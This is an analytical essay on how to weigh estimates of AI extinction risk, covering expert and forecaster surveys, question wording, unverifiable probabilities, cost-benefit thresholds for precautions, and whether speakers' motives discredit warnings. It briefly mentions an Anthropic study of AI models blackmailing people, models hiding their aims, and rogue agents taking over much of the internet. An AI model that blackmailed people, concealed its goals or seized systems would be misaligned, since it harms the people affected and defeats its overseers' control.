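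The institute later checked the forecasts that had come due. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance of this happening by 2025, and the specialists 8.6 percent. Across four questions about AI's progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the specialists 24.6 percent.

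This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on how soon powerful AI will arrive, but it does not show that the specialists are right about extinction. Suppose a superforecaster gave a 40 percent chance to superintelligence by 2100 and a 1 percent chance that it would kill everyone if it arrived. Her estimate of the extinction risk would be 0.4 percent. If the maths results made her certain that superintelligence would arrive by then, her estimate would rise to 1 percent, still a third of the specialists' figure. The rest of the gap depends on whether people could control such a system and survive if they failed, which maths contests do not test.

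Four questions about AI are also a small sample, and anyone who generally expects fast progress would tend to do well on them. Across all the tournament's short-term questions, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. It also found no clear link between a participant's accuracy and his estimate of extinction risk.

### Who enters the field, and who answers

People who work on AI safety give much higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security polled its attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in the field. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

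AI safety researchers have probably thought about the question more than most AI researchers, but many of them chose this work because they were already worried. Suppose 800 of 1,000 computer science students put the risk at 2 percent and the other 200 put it at 30 percent. If 1 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second go into AI safety, the field gains eight people who say 2 percent and twenty who say 30 percent. The median among these recruits is 30 percent, compared with 2 percent among all the students, although nobody has learned anything new. Self-selection can also lower the typical estimate among people who build AI, since someone who expects the technology to kill everyone may refuse to work on it.

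Individual warnings are subject to further selection, because journalists and campaigners choose whom to quote. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, conducted with current and former employees of AI companies. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, put it at about half. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented.

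These numbers are also estimates of different things. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no period, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams could think a slowdown is very likely and therefore put the overall chance far lower.

Critics suspect that the same kind of selection affects Grace's surveys, because worried people may be more willing to take part. She replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 percent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the last page. This means that few people can have quit in protest when they saw the word "extinction".

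Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have taken the survey because they feared AI, yet their median estimate was also 5 percent.

The 85 percent who never responded could, in principle, all think the risk is zero. AI Impacts looked up what it could about them and found that women had responded less often than men, and people who took their first degree in Asia less often than others. Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, so correcting for their lower response rate would probably lower the estimates a little. People who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates, so correcting for theirs would raise them. If worried people were more likely to respond, that could therefore have some effect on the mean, but it is unlikely to explain the 5 percent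 median.

The London survey is at least as open to this kind of bias. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, while AI Impacts puts it at 4 percent. Both are correct, because the first counts the 7,595 people who began the survey, out of 99,516 invited, and the second counts only the 4,260 included in the analysis. AI Impacts' 15 percent response rate for its own survey counts everyone who answered anything, so 7.6 percent is the fairer comparison.

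### How much the wording matters

Survey answers can change a great deal with the wording of the question. In Grace's 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was instead when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and the survey report does not claim to explain it fully.

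The extinction questions had a similar problem in 2023. The median estimate was 10 percent for a catastrophe due to people's inability to control AI, but 5 percent for a catastrophe that AI might cause in any way. The first outcome is a special case of the second, so it cannot be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to be inconsistent. But naming a cause may make a disaster easier to imagine, and a difference between 5 and 10 percent may reflect the wording alone.

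The report on the 2022 tournament describes a much larger effect. Researchers gave one group examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". That group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in the usual way. A drop that large would turn 5 percent into about 1 in 20 million. Perhaps people who write "5 percent" mean "very unlikely".

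Grace doubts this. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million would be more likely to write 0 or 1 percent than 5. Many people also answered 10 or 50 percent, and it would be odd if they too had meant a tiny number. As far as she knows, researchers have seen the lightning effect only once. She also says that respondents who have thought a lot about advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher figures. These are good replies, but they do not explain why a few examples had such a large effect. The examples may have lowered people's answers, just as a percentage scale may raise them.

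Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the objection that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea. Grace points out that half of her respondents first considered everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality.

Sometimes the error is in how others report a number. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the average answer was 23 percent. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the institute's report first presented this as the probability of rapid progress. The two differ because an expert who is sure that 23 percent of the panel will say so expects the other 77 percent to disagree. After readers complained, the institute restored the original wording.

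"Catastrophic" can mislead in the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Its 272 participants gave at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 areas of risk. But they counted a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, a standard Hurricane Katrina would meet, so we can infer almost nothing about extinction from their estimates.

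### Nothing to check the numbers against

A weather forecaster can test her judgment by checking whether it rains on about 30 percent of the days for which she forecast a 30 percent chance. Nobody can test estimates of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened and nobody would be left to record it. There is also no base rate, because there is no record of how often civilisations that build superintelligence survive.

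In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made this their main argument against using such estimates in policy. They considered three possible sources for a probability. Insurers use past frequencies, but there are none for human extinction caused by AI. Scientists can sometimes calculate a risk from a well-tested theory, as they do for asteroids, but there is no such theory of how advanced AI will behave. The remaining source is personal judgment, which is where Carlsmith's 5 percent comes from. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that putting a number on a guess makes it look more reliable than it is.

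They add that a good record on ordinary questions does not show that someone can judge rare disasters. The Brier score, the usual way of scoring forecasts, shows why. It is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 percent. A forecaster who says 1 percent can expect an average score of 0.0099, and one who says 0.01 percent can expect about 0.0100. The second forecaster's estimate is a hundred times too low, but his expected score is only about 1 percent worse. It would take a very large number of such events to tell the two forecasters apart, and extinction can happen at most once.

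Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes a related complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She says that scientific claims have to be falsifiable or they resemble religious ones. Hubinger's estimate has a deadline, but that makes it only slightly easier to test. If everyone is alive in 2036, someone who had put the chance of extinction at 10 percent can say they thought survival was nine times more likely.

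Grace accepts that such forecasts are unreliable and that a good model would be better, but she defends collecting them on two grounds. First, the surveys showed that some people who work in AI do worry about extinction. People used to say that none did, which would have been reassuring if true. Second, she argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, since they always have to assume something about a technology's dangers when they decide to speed it up or regulate it.

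Her first defence succeeds, because even a poor forecaster can truthfully report being worried. Her second shows that someone has to guess, but not that machine learning researchers guess well about wars, governments and human survival. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about precision, but their criticism counts against an estimate of 0.01 percent as much as one of 10 percent. A government that ignores the danger therefore relies on an estimate as untested as Hubinger's. The surveys make it unreasonable to say that informed people see no danger, but a government cannot learn from them whether the risk is 1 percent or 20 percent.

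### When agreement is an echo

Close agreement can make an estimate look more reliable than it is. In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, running each model five times at each of its reasoning settings. The median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The surveyed researchers' answers to the same question had varied five times as much.

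Kauk thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, so their agreement on about 10 percent is less impressive than it would be from 241 people who had examined the evidence separately. The models learned from much of the same writing, including published surveys of experts, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones, but that could be because they shared more training data.

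Two results are harder to explain if the models are only repeating what they have read. More expensive models gave higher estimates, from 7.0 percent for a typical cheap model to 13.2 percent for a typical expensive one. Allowing a model more reasoning hardly changed its best guess but raised the upper limit of its range. Expensive models are usually more capable, so they may understand the danger better. They may also have absorbed more of what worried people have written, and Kauk's data are consistent with either explanation.

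Statisticians have a formula for how much such agreement is worth. Suppose *n* estimates are equally accurate and their errors have an average correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then as reliable as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent estimates. If *r* is 0.5, the average of the 241 models is about as reliable as the average of two independent ones.

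The formula applies to people too. AI researchers attend the same conferences and read the same papers. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,321 answers from 2023 would be worth about ten independent ones. The correlation is probably higher among the 59 people at the February summit, many of whom have discussed this question with one another for years. Nobody has measured the correlation for either group, so these figures are only illustrations. A larger survey of the same community would add little, but a few estimates from people who reached their views in a different way could add a lot. Similarly, getting an answer of "about 10 percent" from three chatbots provides hardly more information than getting it from one.

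## How large the risk must be to justify action

A government may not need to know whether the chance of extinction is 1 percent or 20 percent, because either could be high enough to justify the same precaution. Multiplying the roughly eight billion people alive by a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone gives 80 million expected deaths. This figure is useful for comparing an unlikely disaster with more ordinary ones, although the actual result would be that either everyone dies or nobody does.

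| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| 5% | 400 million |
| 2% | 160 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 0.38% (the superforecasters' median) | 30 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 |

Lowering the estimated risk from 5 to 2 percent removes more than half of the expected deaths but still leaves 160 million, about twice the toll of the Second World War. Lowering it to one in a million leaves 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as occur on the world's roads in two or three days. A rebuttal therefore has to address the size of the risk, which could still be well above 0.1 percent even if the scenarios are speculative and the surveys flawed.

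Putting the risk at one in a million also requires great confidence. Suppose a critic is 99 percent sure of an argument that puts the risk that low, and the risk is 5 percent if the argument is unsound. His overall estimate should then be about 0.05 percent, or 4 million expected deaths. To keep his estimate near one in a million, he would have to put the chance that the argument is unsound at about 1 in 50,000.

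These sums cover only extinction, so a p(doom) that includes disempowerment would make them too high.

### Limits for reactors and asteroids

The American nuclear regulator, the NRC (1997), described a staff proposal to set a target of 1 in 10,000 a year for the chance that a reactor's core is damaged. With nearly 100 reactors, that allows about a 1 percent chance each year of core damage somewhere in the country. Core damage need not hurt anyone outside the plant. For a large release of radiation, American policy in 1986 suggested a limit of 1 in a million a year for each reactor, although the NRC's staff later thought this was stricter than the agency's other safety goals required.

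Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within ten years is roughly 1 percent a year. That is 100 times the target for core damage at one reactor and 10,000 times the suggested limit for a large release. Even a 0.1 percent chance of extinction over ten years would be about 1 in 10,000 a year, the same as the target for core damage, an accident that most people would survive.

For asteroids, a risk of about 1 percent can be enough to prompt official action. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an object more than 10 metres across has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid 2024 YR4, which was large enough to destroy a city but not a country, passed that threshold in January 2025.

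Engineers calculate reactor risks partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has such records for superintelligence. The comparison therefore shows how much danger governments tolerate elsewhere, but it doesn't show that AI exceeds that level. But a reactor's owner must convince the regulator that the plant is safe enough before running it, whereas in much of the debate about AI, people assume that those who warn of the danger must prove it.

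### Jones's estimate

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. On that basis, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, builds on this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He also points out that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent, though he does not claim that this was the right amount.

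His main case makes four assumptions:

- AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and the danger comes once, after ten years.
- Precautions could remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending a whole year's GDP on them would remove half of the removable part.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

Under these assumptions, Jones finds that the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. It is 23.2 percent if the risk is 2 percent, 8.3 percent if the risk is 0.5 percent, and zero if the risk is 0.1 percent. He calculates that spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of about 0.24 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions and risks of up to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent. One percent of American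 GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school.

These results look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, each American would give up about $134,000 over ten years to reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person. The model seems to count the cost of one year of spending instead of ten. If this is corrected, each result requires a risk ten times as large. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP would then make sense at a 10 percent risk, and spending 8.3 percent would make sense at a 5 percent risk. No spending would make sense if the risk were below about 2.4 percent.

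That correction does not change the simpler estimate that removing a 1 percent risk would be worth $100,000 a person. Jones's model also probably underestimates how much safety the first few billion dollars spent on precautions would buy, since people can start with the most promising measures.

### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and says he will use magic to kill a trillion people if you refuse. If you think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected deaths are 1,000, and he can name a larger number if that doesn't persuade you. Yudkowsky called this problem Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. Critics suspect that the extinction argument works the same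 way.

Legal scholars faced a similar problem when some people feared that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth. The American judge Richard Posner valued each life at only $50,000, because what people will pay to avoid a risk isn't proportional to its probability. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) objects that a life is worth the same whatever the probability of losing it. At $5 million for each of six billion people, it puts the loss at $30 quadrillion. If the probability were one in a million, the expected loss would be $30 billion by this method and $300 million by Posner's.

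The Pascal's mugging objection has little force against a risk of 1 percent, because people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any year. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive also limits how much harm anyone can claim is at stake. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then amounts to about eight expected deaths, and that number can rise only if the probability does.

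The limit disappears if the calculation includes people not yet born. With ten trillion future people, a one-in-a-million risk amounts to 10 million expected deaths instead of 8,000. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that this reasoning "overshoots", because it would require governments to reduce the risk even if the present generation had to make extreme sacrifices. They think democratic governments cannot use it as a guide, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Pascal's mugging is therefore a good objection to anyone who relies on a tiny probability and vast future populations, but a poor one to anyone who puts the risk at 1 percent and counts only the living.

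### What delay would cost

Slowing AI could also lead to more deaths, if AI would have cured diseases sooner. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of immediate extinction would be worth taking for AI's benefits. He assumes that AI would raise annual economic growth from 2 percent to 10 percent, and that it may also halve the annual death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people grow richer.

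| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk, death rate also halved |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With a risk aversion of 2, people who are already comfortable gain little from becoming many times richer, so faster growth justifies only a small risk of extinction. Longer life does not lose its value in the same way, so halving the death rate justifies a much larger risk. If risk aversion is 1 or less and AI brings infinite wealth, the model implies that any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable. This is Pascal's mugging again, this time in favour of building AI, and Jones finds the result unappealing.

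*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Growiec and Prettner, is far stricter. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and growth of 30 percent a year, it finds a risk of immediate extinction acceptable only below 0.28 percent. Much of the difference comes from how the two models value life. Growiec and Prettner's figures imply that a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, while Jones uses six years, which is much closer to the value implied by what people pay for safety.

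Both models compare building advanced AI with never building it, but delaying it gives up only the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. In an extension of Jones's model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, the possibilities of a pause for safety research and of growth without advanced AI both weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

If AI would halve a death rate of 1 percent, a year's delay would lead to 40 million more deaths, the same number expected from half a percentage point of extinction risk. When the risk is 5 percent, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes if researchers can use the year to remove more than a tenth of the risk. When the risk is 0.1 percent, even removing all of it would not be enough. The comparison is biased against delay because it assumes that AI would halve the death rate as soon as it arrived. It also counts all deaths equally, although most people who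 die in a normal year are old and extinction would kill every child.

Delay could even increase the danger. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) mentions an argument that faster technological progress can reduce existential risk by making people safe sooner. The argument is most persuasive when people face a continuing danger that new technology could end, such as the yearly risk of a terrible pandemic. It is less persuasive when the danger comes from the new technology itself, unless ways of controlling that technology also improve faster.

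### Precautions that may not work

A large risk from AI would not justify safety spending that failed to reduce it. Similarly, nobody spends money trying to stop nearby stars from exploding, because it would achieve nothing. In Jones's main case, the best level of spending falls to zero if precautions are only a fifth as effective.

This objection could be right at any probability, but it is easier to answer when the risk is larger. A precaution would have to eliminate a 0.1 percent risk to save 8 million expected lives, but it could save as many by reducing a 5 percent risk by one-fiftieth.

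People can avoid Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to using such estimates in policy by working out how large the risk would have to be for a particular measure to be worth its cost. They then only have to judge whether the risk is above or below that level, which is easier than choosing a figure.

A Financial Times column reprinted by The Irish Times argues, without using probabilities, that slowing down is rational when risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. It adds that rogue agents taking over much of the internet would be bad enough, even without extinction. That is a good reason for some precaution, but a government can't use it to work out how much to give up.

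### Cheap measures and costly ones

The United States has about 340 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion, counting only American lives. The next table uses this value to find the lowest risk at which four measures would pay for themselves over ten years. The measures' costs and effects are invented, but they show how much that minimum can vary.

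| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of the risk it removes | Risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models and reporting incidents | $1 billion | 1% | 0.03% |
| A large safety research programme | $31 billion (0.1% of GDP) | 5% | 0.2% |
| A halt that every country joins | 5% of GDP | 50% | 0.9% |
| A halt while rivals continue | 5% of GDP | 10% | 4.6% |

Someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38 percent should support the first two measures and reject both halts. At 2 percent, the joint halt also becomes worthwhile, and at 5 percent, so does halting while rivals continue. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million would reject all four as protection against extinction, though testing might still be worthwhile because it also catches ordinary faults. The table leaves out delayed medical progress. Including it would raise the risk needed to justify either halt.

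The objection that the risk estimates can't be defended is therefore much stronger against a halt than against testing. Informed estimates fall on both sides of the 0.9 percent risk needed to justify a joint halt, so the case for one depends on whose judgment a government trusts. Far fewer fall below the 0.03 percent needed to justify testing. Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside companies is also a low-cost measure, while his proposed limits on the pace of progress could cost much more.

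Cheap measures, such as tests and incident reports, can also show whether more expensive ones are necessary. If they revealed that models were hiding their aims, a government might raise its estimate of extinction risk from 0.5 to 3 percent and begin to favour a joint halt. If years of good tests found no sign of this, it might lower the estimate and spend less. This gradual approach requires enough time, because a halt that every country joins could take years to negotiate.

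## What a speaker's motive shows about a claim

Few people can work out the risk from AI for themselves. Most rely partly on others, many of whom stand to gain from a particular answer because they run an AI company, sell chips to one or raise money to study the danger. Anyone choosing between a modest measure, such as testing, and a drastic one, such as halting development, therefore has to decide how much to discount what these people say.

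### Explaining a belief without refuting it

The writer C. S. Lewis complained that people had stopped refuting their opponents and were instead explaining why they held their views. He called this habit Bulverism, after an imaginary boy named Ezekiel Bulver. In the passage that Worldview Bulletin reprints, Ezekiel hears his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. "Oh you say that because you are a man," his mother replies, and the boy concludes that nobody needs to refute anything. The father's claim about triangles is true whatever his motive for making it.

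Lewis allowed questions about motive, but only after checking the claim itself. Futility Closet (2023) quotes his example of a man who has added up his bank balance. You can find out whether his total is right only by doing the sum yourself, not by asking how much he wants to be rich. If he got it wrong, you can then ask why. A reader's comment under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) adds Lewis's distinction between causes and reasons. Every belief has causes, such as upbringing or salary, but only some causes are also reasons to think the belief true. A Bulverist assumes that he has reasons for his own belief and that his opponent's belief has only causes.

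Philosophers call the wider mistake of judging whether a claim is true by where it came from the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is a poor reason to believe that benzene is a ring, but chemists accept the structure because experiments support it.

However, pointing out a speaker's interest is not always a fallacy. David Hitchcock's *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* describes a 2005 lecture on climate change in which the lecturer showed a slide saying that nearly all criticism of climate predictions was backed by people with much to lose. Hitchcock later suggested to the lecturer that this was a warning to examine the critics' arguments closely, and the lecturer agreed. Treating bias as proof that the critics were wrong would be a mistake, but Hitchcock doubts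 that people argue this way. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, likewise sees no logical mistake in an attack that raises only a provisional doubt.

They may be too generous about how such attacks work in practice. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that listeners' biases can make an irrelevant attack seem effective even when they recognise that it is irrelevant. Someone who hears that a warning is a sales pitch may stop wondering whether it is true.

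Douglas Walton argues in *Case Study of the Use of a Circumstantial Ad Hominem in Political Argumentation* (2000) that a weak argument becomes a fallacy when it gets in the way of the discussion's purpose. If people are trying to find out how dangerous AI is, saying "you sell AI, so I will check your evidence carefully" helps them, while saying "you sell AI, so I needn't look at your evidence" stops them. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, discuss the stronger claim that a person's situation makes it inappropriate for him to take a certain view. Applied to AI, that claim would silence most of the people who know how the systems work.

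### Testimony and evidence that others can check

Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" is a personal judgment published without a calculation, so an outsider can only ask how far to trust him. Carlsmith's 5 percent is also a personal judgment, but a reader who disagrees with one of his premises can change its probability and multiply again, and his new salary from Anthropic doesn't affect the result. The theorem by Turner and colleagues depends even less on trust, because a proof is valid or invalid regardless of who paid for it.

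Much of the evidence about AI falls between these cases. Other researchers can test models in a situation like the one in Anthropic's blackmail study, but they can't repeat METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, because much of the evidence is secret. A source's ties to the companies therefore matter a good deal for METR's estimate and very little for the blackmail results.

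The same person can make both kinds of claim. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* discloses that its writer's fiancé works at Anthropic. Readers have reason to be careful with the writer's opinion of the company, but they can check the article's quotations from Vice President JD Vance against a recording of the speech.

Checking also takes skill. The philosopher Alvin Goldman calls a statement "esoteric" if only specialists are in a position to judge it. To a reader without the mathematics, even a proof is partly testimony, because she has to rely on other people to find any mistakes. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five things a non-specialist can use to choose between experts who disagree:

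- the arguments they give, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each
- what qualified people think of their competence
- their interests and biases
- their record on earlier questions

Goldman thinks a listener with no other evidence should trust an unbiased expert more than a clearly biased one. On AI, the listener usually has other evidence.

On Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It website, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* dismisses questions about executives' motives more completely, arguing that they "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave". That is correct, but motives do matter to a reader who can't assess the technical arguments and has to decide whom to believe. Yudkowsky and Soares also have a book to sell, though by their own reasoning that doesn't refute what they wrote in it.

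### How much a warning should change an estimate

Goldman imagines that you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. You believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. If he had just told you that a red van was going by, you have lost your reason to think so, but you haven't learned that there was no red van.

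Discovering a motive has a similar effect, and its size depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 20 percent chance that the risk from AI is serious. She can picture 100 technologies that look equally worrying, 20 of which are seriously dangerous, and count how many would prompt a warning.

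| Who gives the warning | Warnings about the 20 dangerous ones | Warnings about the 80 others | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the risk is serious, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful expert with nothing to gain (warns of 80% and 20%) | 16 | 16 | 4 | 50% |
| Someone who profits from warnings (90% and 70%) | 18 | 56 | 1.3 | 24% |
| Someone who would warn regardless (100% and 100%) | 20 | 80 | 1 | 20% |

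If she took the speaker for a disinterested expert and then learned that he profits from warnings, her estimate should fall from 50 to about 24 percent. The motive argument is right that his motive can justify a large drop. But learning about it removes only what the warning had added. Even if he would have said the same thing whatever the truth, she returns to 20 percent, where she was before the warning, and has no reason to go lower.

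A critic who dismisses a warning because the speaker has a motive to give it, and concludes that the danger is negligible, must therefore have thought it negligible already. He may have good grounds for that view, such as Thorstad's or LeCun's arguments, but the speaker's motive isn't one of them.

Extra warnings add little if the speakers repeat each other. Goldman calls someone a "non-discriminating reflector" of an expert if they are as likely to agree when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. Suppose a disinterested expert's warning leaves a reader 50 percent confident that the claim is true. If a colleague would back the expert 80 percent of the time whether the warning was correct or mistaken, his agreement leaves her at 50 percent. If he would back a correct warning 80 percent of the time but a mistaken one only 40 percent of the time, his agreement raises her estimate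 to 67 percent. His agreement can count as evidence even if he didn't reach his view independently, as long as he would have caught some of the expert's mistakes.

### When a motive should move the estimate further

The starting estimate may also rest on interested sources. Suppose the reader's estimate was 5 percent before she spent a year reading AI companies' blogs, and the blogs raised it to 20 percent. If she learns that the companies would have published the same posts whatever the truth, she should go back to 5 percent. In practice this correction is hard to make, because few people remember what they believed before they heard the warnings or know which newspaper articles began as company announcements. A reader who reached 20 percent from Carlsmith's premises would need to lower her estimate less.

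A warning can also count against a danger if people are more likely to give it when the danger is imaginary. Perhaps a company with a dangerous product would keep quiet for fear of regulators, while one with a harmless product would boast about its power. If companies warned of 40 percent of real dangers and 70 percent of imaginary ones, a warning would lower the estimated probability that a danger is real from 20 to 12.5 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but anyone who relies on it has to show that companies behave this way.

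A company that profits from fear has every reason to look for proof of danger, so it has probably looked hard, and a failure to find any would be evidence against the danger. Suppose we start with a 20 percent estimate that the risk is serious, and a thorough search would find proof 60 percent of the time if it were and never if it weren't. Finding nothing would then lower the estimate to about 9 percent. The incidents of 2026 mean that the companies have found some evidence, though not proof.

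A developer's motives can also affect the danger itself. A company that cares only about money may cut its testing short to release a product sooner. Someone who believes the worst about AI executives and thinks very powerful systems are possible has reason to worry more about extinction.

### What happened with medicines and cigarettes

Interests distort what people report, and medicine has the best measurements of how much. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies in its 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review reports that company-funded studies found the product effective 27 percent more often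 and reached favourable overall conclusions 34 percent more often. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found a product effective, about 64 of every 100 company-funded ones would.

The reviewers rated the evidence on effectiveness as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had only four papers on harmful side effects and could not tell whether funding made a difference there.

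Goldman cites a starker result from a 1999 study of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. A company's favourable report is therefore weak evidence for a drug, but an unfavourable one is strong evidence against it, because the company had good reason not to publish it.

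Sponsors can influence a study without inventing data. They can choose the question, design the trial, report only the favourable results and put a positive "spin" on the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). Cochrane's reviewers found that the usual checks on a study's methods did not reveal this influence. Company-funded studies did as well as the others on most of those checks and better on one, concealing who was receiving which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often.

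A result can be misleading even if others can repeat it. For example, an AI company that tried 50 scenarios and published only the most alarming one would give a misleading picture, even if that scenario produced the same result every time.

The size of the effect varies. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Some of that gap could arise because companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of supplements in infant formula, found no significant link between funding and conclusions. The conclusions were positive in 32 of the 40 industry-funded trials and 7 of the 11 independent ones, but a modest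 bias could easily have gone unnoticed in such a small sample.

In all these cases, researchers looked for distortion by comparing studies with different sources of funding. Suspicion led them to look there, but they could not have worked out from suspicion alone that the figure was 27 percent rather than 5 or 500.

With cigarettes, too, scientists established the danger decades before the public could read what the companies privately thought. In 1950 the British researchers Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that hospital patients with lung cancer were more likely to be heavy smokers than similar patients without it. In January 1954 American cigarette companies took out advertisements in hundreds of newspapers, saying that nobody had proved the link. Ten years later the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer. The companies' internal papers, which showed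 how much their own scientists had privately accepted, mostly became public through lawsuits in the 1990s.

The habit seems to have lasted. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not passed peer review.

Cigarette companies lied to make their product look safe, whereas some AI executives warn that theirs could cause extinction. The New Republic, which is critical of Amodei and Altman, notes that they have been among the most outspoken people about the risks of their own products, unlike the heads of fossil fuel companies. The tobacco record is therefore a better reason to distrust a company that calls its AI safe than one that calls it dangerous. It doesn't show that the second company is trustworthy, because warnings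 may benefit the company in other ways.

### The Las Vegas Review-Journal editorial

A September 2026 editorial in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, reprinted by Times Leader, is a good example because it is short and fairly careful. The editors quote Amodei, Coxon and Hubinger and grant that AI "undoubtedly poses real and novel concerns", but argue that the executives' call for a slowdown comes from the "old playbook of regulatory capture".

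Their only evidence for this is a comparison with NV Energy, Nevada's main electricity company, which fought hard to keep its monopoly. The comparison shows that some companies welcome government control that protects them. That supports a suspicion about AI companies' motives, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous, just as a power company's lobbying for a monopoly doesn't affect whether live wires can kill.

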